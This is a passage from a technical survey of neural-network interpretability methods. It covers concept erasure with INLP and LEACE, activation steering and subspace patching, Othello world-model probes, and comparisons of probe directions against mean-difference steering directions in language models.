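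Two further checks support the part-of-speech result. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model each word's true part of speech and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy recovered to 97%. Doing the same for grammatical role raised accuracy to only 74%, so that removal had evidently deleted other information too. In the second check, which hid the words from BERT, removing part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect errors across grammatical categories if the model had lost part of speech, but would have no particular reason to expect them from general damage.

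Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with LEACE, removing the property from one layer at a time. After LEACE removed 17 dimensions, linear classifiers could do no better than guessing, whereas a classifier still beat guessing after INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues, who had subtracted the effect of random removal at each layer, had also found the largest loss at layer 11 when the words were visible. The peak at layer 6 is therefore probably due more to how much INLP removed than to how much the model uses part of speech there.

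### When removal has no effect

A network can recover a concept after an analyst removes it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, while leaving the input words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it in the second half of the network, the probes were 17 to 46 points less accurate. The later layers may have used nonlinear traces that INLP missed, copied the information from other tokens, or worked it out again from the word's identity.

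A null result also applies only to the layer where the removal took place. Phrase boundaries seemed irrelevant at BERT's final layer, but when the words were hidden, removing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. The model may use the boundaries at layer 6 and no longer use them by the final layer.

Belrose and colleagues close off these routes by removing the concept from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, run the edited activations forward, fit LEACE again at the second layer, and so on. They work in this order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might leave some of the concept in place. Scrubbing is impractical with INLP because deleting dozens of dimensions at every layer reduces a model's output to gibberish.

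They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured their prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random removal | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
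| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. LEACE and SAL both remove all of the concept's linear information, so the gap between their effects measures how much more SAL damages other information. The researchers note that they would have overestimated the concept's effect if they had used only SAL.

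LEACE probably does damage beyond removing part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, both Pythia models in the table did worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model do worse than if it ignored the context. More likely, the edited activations were unlike any that the later layers had learned to process.

### When removal has an effect

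Deleting random directions only partly controls for damage, because it matches the number of deleted dimensions but not the size of the change. In LLaMA 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, 17 random directions carry on average 0.4% of the variance. The directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry many times more, so deleting them could disrupt the model more regardless of what they represent. A stricter control would delete directions that carry the same variance but are unrelated to the concept.

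Removing a direction can mislead even with a perfectly matched control if the direction represents the wrong thing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can find such a direction even under conditions that seem ideal. They assume that the concept and the network's task occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every example correctly. A maximum-margin probe will still put weight on the task's coordinates if those coordinates also separate the concept's classes among the examples closest to the boundary.

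We can see this with four invented people, where the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents profession:

| Person | Activation | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, engineer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, teacher | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Gender and profession are evenly mixed, and the first coordinate alone identifies everyone's gender. But a boundary that uses only that coordinate passes within a distance of 1 of the two people nearest it, a female teacher and a male engineer. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally is at least 1.41 from everyone, so an SVM chooses the direction (1, 1).

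Suppose the network predicts profession from the sign of the second coordinate and never uses gender. It classifies all four people correctly before the removal, but afterwards two of them are at zero and it can't classify them. A woman teacher at (3, 1) would move to (1, −1), and the network would call her an engineer. An analyst would see accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the network had been using gender. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to amnesic probing. The removal also fails to erase gender, since the woman and man who aren't at zero still differ in the first coordinate.

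Repeating the projection, as INLP does, makes things worse because each round that removes a new direction shortens the activations, and INLP can eventually delete everything. Kumar and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including one of tweets and one for judging whether sentences contradict each other. As the correlation between the concept and the task grew, INLP removed more of the task's features, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they applied INLP to a classifier that didn't use the concept, the classifier either started using it or became less accurate at its task.

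LEACE would work well for the four people, because their mean difference lies entirely along the gender coordinate. It fails when the task's features differ on average between the concept's classes. In the previous section's horse and grass example, the mean difference was (1, 2), because most of the horses stood in fields. LEACE has to remove this whole difference, or a linear classifier could still use the grass to predict the horses. Suppose the network's output is the grass number, which averages 2 higher for photographs with horses. LEACE reduces that gap to zero, so the output appears to depend on horses even though the network uses only grass.

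Wang and colleagues avoid damage by measuring sensitivity without deleting anything. For each token, they compute the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the token's activation. They find the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by a linear probe's weights. A random k-dimensional subspace would hold k/d of the total on average, where d is the dimension of the activation. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the observed share and k/d, and subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random word labels. In Pythia-1B, the result was positive in 90% of their measurements from training step 64 onward. This shows that the loss is sensitive to these subspaces, though a probe that had picked up a correlated feature could also produce a positive result.

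### Components behind the probe and the output

We can also delete the parts of the network that produce the probe's score, rather than the direction itself, and see whether the model's output depends on them too. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using mean-difference probes for toxicity, sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness. They replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce that part's output from a small number of active components. For each prompt, they then traced which components contributed most to a probe's score and which to the model's next token.

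They deleted three groups of components in turn: those that contributed only to the probe, only to the output, and to both. Each cell below gives Gemma's average probe score after the deletion, followed by the share of prompts where the model's most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe only | Output only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
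| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to represent a concept and to generate text. The first two groups of components do behave very differently. Deleting the components that fed only the toxicity probe cut the probe's score by more than half without changing any next token.

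But part of this result is expected, because the first group excludes every component that the tracing found important for the next token. Deleting that group should therefore leave the token unchanged. The experiment confirms that the tracing was accurate for three of the four concepts. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of the concept, because deleting the shared components affected both the concept score and the next token. For toxicity, it lowered the score even further and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. For truthfulness, it removed 93% of the score and changed 67% of tokens.

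The paper also doesn't control for the general damage caused by deleting components. It compares each deletion only with the intact model, so we don't know how many tokens would change after deleting an equal number of random components. This matters most for the output-only groups in Gemma, which were about 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only groups. The test also used 50 prompts per concept and measured only the next token, so it could miss a concept that affects the text a sentence later. For example, when a model reads an insult quoted in a harassment report, the toxicity may affect the rest of its reply but not the next word.

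In Llama, deleting the probe-only components never changed the next token, and deleting the output-only ones always did. For truthfulness, the probe was only 55% accurate and the probe-only group had about 11 components. Deleting those 11 or so barely changed even the probe's score, so we can't tell from this case whether Llama uses truthfulness.

### A model that encodes an answer it doesn't give

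In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions where the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained probes on questions that agree with common sense and tested them on 80 that don't. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time.

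They then tested whether the model uses the direction. They paired 30 questions of the form "does A cause B?" with their reversals, "does B cause A?", and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Qwen2.5-7B's next-token distributions for the two questions in each pair. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The direction came from the main way activations differed within such pairs.

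| Removed at layer 27 | Fall in divergence |
|---|---|
| Direction from commonsense pairs | 96.3% |
| Direction from nonsense pairs | 31.7% |
| Random direction | None |
| All linear information about the label (LEACE) | 21.6% |

The first row shows that removing the direction changes the output, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the direction was chosen because activations differ along it within pairs, and layer 27 is the model's last block, so removing it there should make the two outputs more alike whatever it represents. LEACE, which removes what linearly predicts the label, had a much smaller effect. This suggests that most of the difference between the paired outputs comes from something other than the label, such as which of the two things the question names first.

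Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with the question's format, so they built six families of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. Probes on Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were right every time, but so were the models' output answers. These questions therefore support the claim that the answer can be decoded, but show no gap between what the models encode and what they output. A probe fitted to one wording of the original questions averaged only 67% on other wordings.

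Changing the question format gives behavioural evidence that the models had the information. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when choosing between two options that stated the causal direction explicitly, compared with 26.3% when answering an ordinary question about the cause. The correct option was always A, but a general preference for A can't explain the result, because the same model picked A only about 38% of the time when A and B stood for yes and no.

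The direction influences the output, but adjusting it did little to improve accuracy. Setting its component to the average value from commonsense questions raised accuracy only from 50% to 51%, and larger changes did no better. Ding and Zhang then took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and replaced its entire last-token activation at layer 27 with one from a commonsense question it had got right. This corrected 24 of the answers, while activations from random questions corrected 13. The difference suggests that the full activation contains information relevant to the answer that the single direction lacks.

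## What happens when the direction is added or exchanged?

When analysts change a concept instead of removing it, they can often predict the new output exactly. For example, if a direction represents which player owns one disc on a game board, changing it should make certain moves legal and others illegal. Damage to the network is unlikely to produce those specific changes.

### Steering and exchange

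Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction to the activation while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the unit vector and α is the strength. Exchange takes the amount from another input instead. If h_A and h_B are the activations for inputs A and B at the same layer, exchanging A's component into B gives

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Exchanging the direction replaces B's component along v with A's and leaves the rest of B's activation unchanged. Many papers call this subspace activation patching or an interchange intervention.

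Exchange uses values that the network produces on real inputs, whereas steering can produce values far outside that range. In an invented example, the component c along a stripes direction averages 0 for horses and 3 for zebras, and a later unit outputs max(0, c − 8). The value of c stays well below 8 on every photograph, so the unit always outputs 0. Steering a horse photograph with c = 0 at strength α = 3 leaves the output at 0, but α = 30 raises it to 22. An analyst who tried only α = 30 would see a large effect from a unit that is never active on real photographs. Steering studies should therefore report results for a range of strengths and compare those strengths with how much activations naturally vary along the direction.

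Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so steering also needs a control. The usual control is a random direction of the same length, but as with removal, it is a weak one, because the concept direction may have a larger effect only because it disrupts the model more.

Sadeghi and Becker compare directions, including random ones, at strengths that disrupt the model equally instead of at equal lengths. They measure disruption as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions with and without steering on neutral sentences. They caution that two directions can disrupt predictions on neutral text equally and still damage performance on the task itself by different amounts.

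Steering three language models along a direction for "unknown" as they answered factual questions made them decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied from sample to sample. Where a model had kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering therefore didn't make the models decline indiscriminately, although a model that is already unsure may be easier to push towards declining.

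### A network that predicts Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated games to predict legal next moves. The network saw only lists of squares such as "E3", and was not given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate rose to just 0.02% when they trained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

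They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not far below the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network uses this representation, they edited activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They used gradient descent, repeatedly moving the activation a small step in the direction that most reduced the probe's error on the altered board. If the altered board has N legal moves, those should be the network's N most likely moves. They counted every illegal move among the network's top N and every legal move missing from those N. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice.

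The edits reduced the average count from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training can't have included games leading to these boards, so the network must be combining information about individual squares.

The edits covered five consecutive layers. In one example, after an edit at the first of these layers, the next layer changed the disc back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the activations at earlier moves still represent the true board, and later layers use them. Editing a single layer has a smaller effect.

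### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that the board is linearly decodable, provided the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. As mentioned in the first section, this change of labels raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75% to more than 99%.

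We can see why a linear probe fails for colour by describing each disc with two numbers. The first is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They are arranged like the striped and plain animals at the corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two colours, and the difference between their means is zero. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying the two numbers.

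Even the linear colour probes' 75% accuracy is not evidence that they detected colour. About 53% of squares are empty, and these are easy to recognise because a square stops being empty once it appears in the list of moves. A probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs alone would allow. A score at or below this floor doesn't by itself show that the activations contain anything beyond those inputs.

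If Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and a linear colour probe would have looked nearly perfect. The same probe would have given almost every disc the wrong colour on positions with white to move. A probe can therefore score poorly because the analyst's categories differ from the network's, or score well only because the two coincide in the sample. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as projecting our preconceptions onto the model.

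With the new labels, they could edit the board by steering. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's vector for "mine" on that square to the activation at every layer. The table shows the average error count, measured as before.

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo one capture from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |
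| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

An average count of 0.10 means 0.05 wrong moves per position, so the network's top moves were exactly right for at least 95% of the altered boards. Editing by gradient descent with the nonlinear probe does about as well. The third row uses a separate direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc, which they found was also linearly decodable.

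The main comparison here is with no edit rather than with random vectors. That is less of a weakness than usual, because a random vector would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular altered board.

### Later work on Othello

The result holds for other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features.

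In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Editing the network's representation of the board with probe vectors fitted on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in either variant as using vectors fitted on the variant itself. Yet for the game with disappearing discs, the two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, which corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about the exact direction the network uses.

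They also steered which game's rules a network applied. Some lists of moves are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. They fitted directions for which game was being played in three parts of the network, using one set of these lists, and tested them on another. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, they measured the share of probability that went to ordinary Othello's moves. The share was 0.48 without steering. Steering raised it to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01, depending on the sign of the steering, and the effect grew steadily with strength.

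As a control, they steered an attention head that ranked second in its layer for distinguishing the games, using a direction fitted for that head. The share didn't change. This control is stricter than a random vector because its direction was fitted to distinguish the games.

### Steering image descriptions

Descriptions of photographs are harder to grade than outputs in the Othello experiments, where the rules determine which outputs are correct. Rajaram and colleagues studied LLaVA-Next, the image-describing model from the section on layers. They averaged its activations over an image's tokens and trained linear probes to identify which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the image belonged to. The probes were about as accurate as linear classifiers on the outputs of networks designed for images.

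Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for two randomly chosen classes. It was added to every image token at one layer while the model processed a photograph of the first class. The model then answered questions such as what the image showed and where such a thing is usually found. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer for coherence and how closely it matched the target class. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters.

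Class-mean vectors could move the descriptions to the target class while keeping them coherent. They did far better than vectors derived from the class names, which did no better than random ones. The results are curves showing the trade-off between the two scores over a range of strengths. They don't give the percentage of descriptions successfully changed, so we can't say how often steering works. The scores may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, since three of the nine questions name one or both classes and so can put the target's name in the prompt.

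Results at intermediate strengths suggest that the vectors represent more than the target class. When the researchers steered a photograph of two lions, the model first described two people in lion costumes and then, at a higher strength, two people with backpacks. For a photograph of a pot on a stove, the description gained a person's hands before it changed to a man in a suit at a podium. Rajaram and colleagues point out that steered descriptions keep some of the original scene, but the people are new and probably come from the target photographs. If most pictures of backpacks show someone wearing one, their mean activation also represents people, so adding the vector adds people to the description.

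### A pathway that is normally inactive

Exchange avoids extreme values along the direction, but it can still put the network in a state that no input produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit passes the input to the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero.

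Now suppose the input is 1, and we exchange different components with those from an input of 5:

| Component taken from input 5 | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The output in the last row is exactly what we would expect if this direction carried the input. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit, and the exchange spreads that difference equally over the first two units. This raises the second unit from 0 to 2, which changes the output through a connection that is inactive for every real input.

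The other tests would not reveal the problem. A probe along this direction recovers the input perfectly, the output's gradient along it is 1.41, and projecting out the direction makes the output zero for every input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names, and end just before the other, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary". They exchanged activations between two versions of a sentence that differ in the order of the first two names, which should make the model give the repeated name a higher probability than the other name. They found the direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a vector by gradient descent until exchanging the activations' components along it has the desired effect.

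They made the exchange in two places. One was the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward part, which expands the activation to 3,072 numbers before compressing it to 768. At least 2,304 of the dimensions there have no effect on anything later. The other was the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the difference between the correct name's logit and the other name's. A reduction of 100% makes the names equally likely on average.

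| What they exchanged | Reduction | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

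In the hidden units, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and exchanging the entire activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three exchanges have similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that only the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's normal computation. They also found an effective direction in the hidden units after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions exist whether or not the layer has learned anything relevant.

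### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores can make good directions fail the test too. In the copying network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). The output responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1), so the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along this vector without rescaling it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test even though it is the only unit that passes the input on. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that this is a fact about the network, not an illusion.

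The example works only if the vector keeps its length of 0.45. The exchange formula uses unit vectors, and scaling the vector to length one returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say that scaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. Scaling doesn't fix the test in the copying network, because the direction (1, 1, 0) has the same readable part after scaling and would also pass. The test can't distinguish the two cases in a network whose output depends on only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, whose hidden units have up to 768 readable dimensions.

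Their other objections concern the experiments:

- The exchange in the hidden units changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can report a 50% reduction when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts by giving the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other one, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring this down to about 6.5 times. The effect is real, though too small to change most answers.
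- In a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer. This objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the sentences about names, where the test used new names and sentence templates.

The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, exchanging activations along the best direction produced the expected answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the hidden units. Like the other group, they conclude that the hidden units carry hardly any information about the order of the names.

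### From possible influence to normal use

A successful intervention shows that a direction can influence the output at that layer and strength. Showing that it normally does requires evidence from unaltered runs. Activations on ordinary inputs should differ along the part of the direction that later layers read, by about as much as the intervention moved them. The copying network fails this check because its second unit is zero for every input.

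Researchers can also trace which parts of the network write to the direction and which read it. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write to the residual-stream direction they had found by exchange. They also computed the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the later heads that copy the name. Its cosine similarity with the residual-stream direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They recommend working in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it and so can't bypass an edit there. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues found that when a move appears in the list, attention heads in the first layer write a vector nearly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.86.

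Disabling a mechanism on ordinary inputs gives further evidence if the inputs include cases where the mechanism matters. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the parts that distinguish the two games, the probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115, and an overall average would have hidden most of this effect.

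Whether a model uses a direction can vary between inputs. From about the middle of an Othello game, the network's top moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the board state that probes read from it. This still happened when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares that make each move legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still changed the predicted moves almost perfectly, so in some of these positions the network may respond to a representation it didn't need to find the moves.

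## Is the direction that separates best also the one that changes the model most?

The direction that separates best is usually not the one that changes the model most, at least in the language models that researchers have tested. A probe for whether an answer is true can have an AUROC of 0.96, yet its direction can change a model's preferences among answers only a fifth as much as the mean-difference direction does. For sentiment, the gap can be much smaller, and its size depends on the texts used to fit the direction.

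### Scoring an activation and moving it

The Fisher discriminant puts weight on a coordinate unrelated to the concept when doing so cancels noise in another coordinate. Steering with the discriminant adds this vector to the activation, so it also shifts the unrelated coordinate.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the mean difference is along (1, 0), and the discriminant, scaled to length one, is (0.78, −0.62). The effect of a step along either one depends on what the later layers compute:

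| Output | Unit step along the mean difference | Unit step along the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.8h₁ + h₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| h₁ − 0.8h₂ | 1 | 1.28 |

The third output subtracts noise exactly as the classifier does, and the discriminant changes it at least as much as any other unit vector does. The other two outputs respond more to the mean difference than to the discriminant. We can't determine which case we are in from labelled activations, because they contain no information about the later layers.

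### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues give the main theoretical account of how reading and steering directions could be related. It applies to a language model's last layer, where each possible next token y has a vector γ(y). The token's score is h·γ(y), and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four words, with these output vectors: "king" at (−1, −1.5), "queen" at (1, −0.5), and the French words "roi" at (−1, 0.5) and "reine" at (1, 1.5). "Queen" minus "king" is (2, 1), and so is "reine" minus "roi". For an activation h, the log-odds of the female word over the male one are therefore h·(2, 1) in either language, so (2, 1) is the vector for reading gender. Adding (2, 1) to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 5, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 2, making the model more likely to switch to French.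 Adding (2.5, 0) instead has the same effect on gender without changing the odds of French over English.

Park and colleagues require a steering vector to be selective in this way. It must leave alone every concept that can vary independently of the target, as language can vary independently of gender. Their causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes such concepts perpendicular. The version they use in practice is

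⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, the inner product also converts one kind of direction into the other: the steering vector is C⁻¹ times the reading vector. For the four words, C = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25], and C⁻¹(2, 1) = (2, 0), which points along the selective direction.

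*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same idea as a change of coordinates. We can multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix and every activation by the inverse of its transpose without changing any probability. With the right matrix, we can use one vector both to measure the concept and to steer it, instead of the two we need in the model's ordinary coordinates.

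The account has limits besides applying only to the last layer. Using the vocabulary's covariance works in the example because the four words balance gender and language. If most of the French words were feminine, the two concepts would no longer be perpendicular. Park and colleagues found the expected geometry in LLaMA-2, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this perpendicularity appears "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Finding it is therefore weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning.

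### Early comparisons

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction on true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. They first swapped activations between a true statement and a false one, and found that the activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model labelled it TRUE or FALSE. They then fitted directions at that position and added them to the model's activations while it judged statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'".

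The table shows how far each direction moved false statements towards the label TRUE. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Training statements | 13B, logistic | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
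| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. With the four sets of factual statements, counting edits both from false to true and from true to false, the mean difference had the stronger effect on the model in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was large in the smaller model and often slight in the larger one.

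Part of the gap may come from step length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would give the average false statement the probe score of the average true one. The scaled mean-difference vector is the whole mean difference, while the scaled logistic vector is only as long as the mean difference's component along the logistic probe's direction, which is shorter. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, the logistic step is 30% as long.

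The last row of the table is odd because its training texts were passages ending in a likely or an unlikely token, rather than factual statements. In the Spanish statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability the 70B model assigned to the text, so a direction for likely text could have changed the label without representing truth.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each concept they used 144 training texts, half written by GPT-4o-mini to include the concept. The test texts included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they added the vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction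 and fluency. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. They used separate instructions to pick the best steering strength for each method and concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
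| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. The steering strength was chosen separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer than one between vectors of equal length. Both methods steered far worse than asking the model to include the concept.

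The last two rows use features from a sparse autoencoder. Choosing features by how well they classify the training texts raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders steer much better when features are selected and labelled differently. Their rebuttal doesn't concern the comparison between the probe and the mean difference.

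ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single vector by training it for detection and steering together. It did well on both, so one vector can sometimes serve both goals. A vector trained only for detection may steer poorly because its training doesn't optimize for steering.

### The range between the discriminant and the mean difference

These studies compared a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a continuous family:

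w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

This is the ridge direction from the section on fitting, where Σ is the within-class covariance. It approaches the mean difference m as λ grows. They tested 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. They also tested m itself.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer slightly before the middle of each. For truthfulness, they fitted directions to true and false answers from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. They measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They showed the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight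 positive words against eight negative ones.

To compare directions fairly, they allowed each the same side effect on unrelated text:

1. They steered at six strengths, each a fixed fraction of the activation's length.
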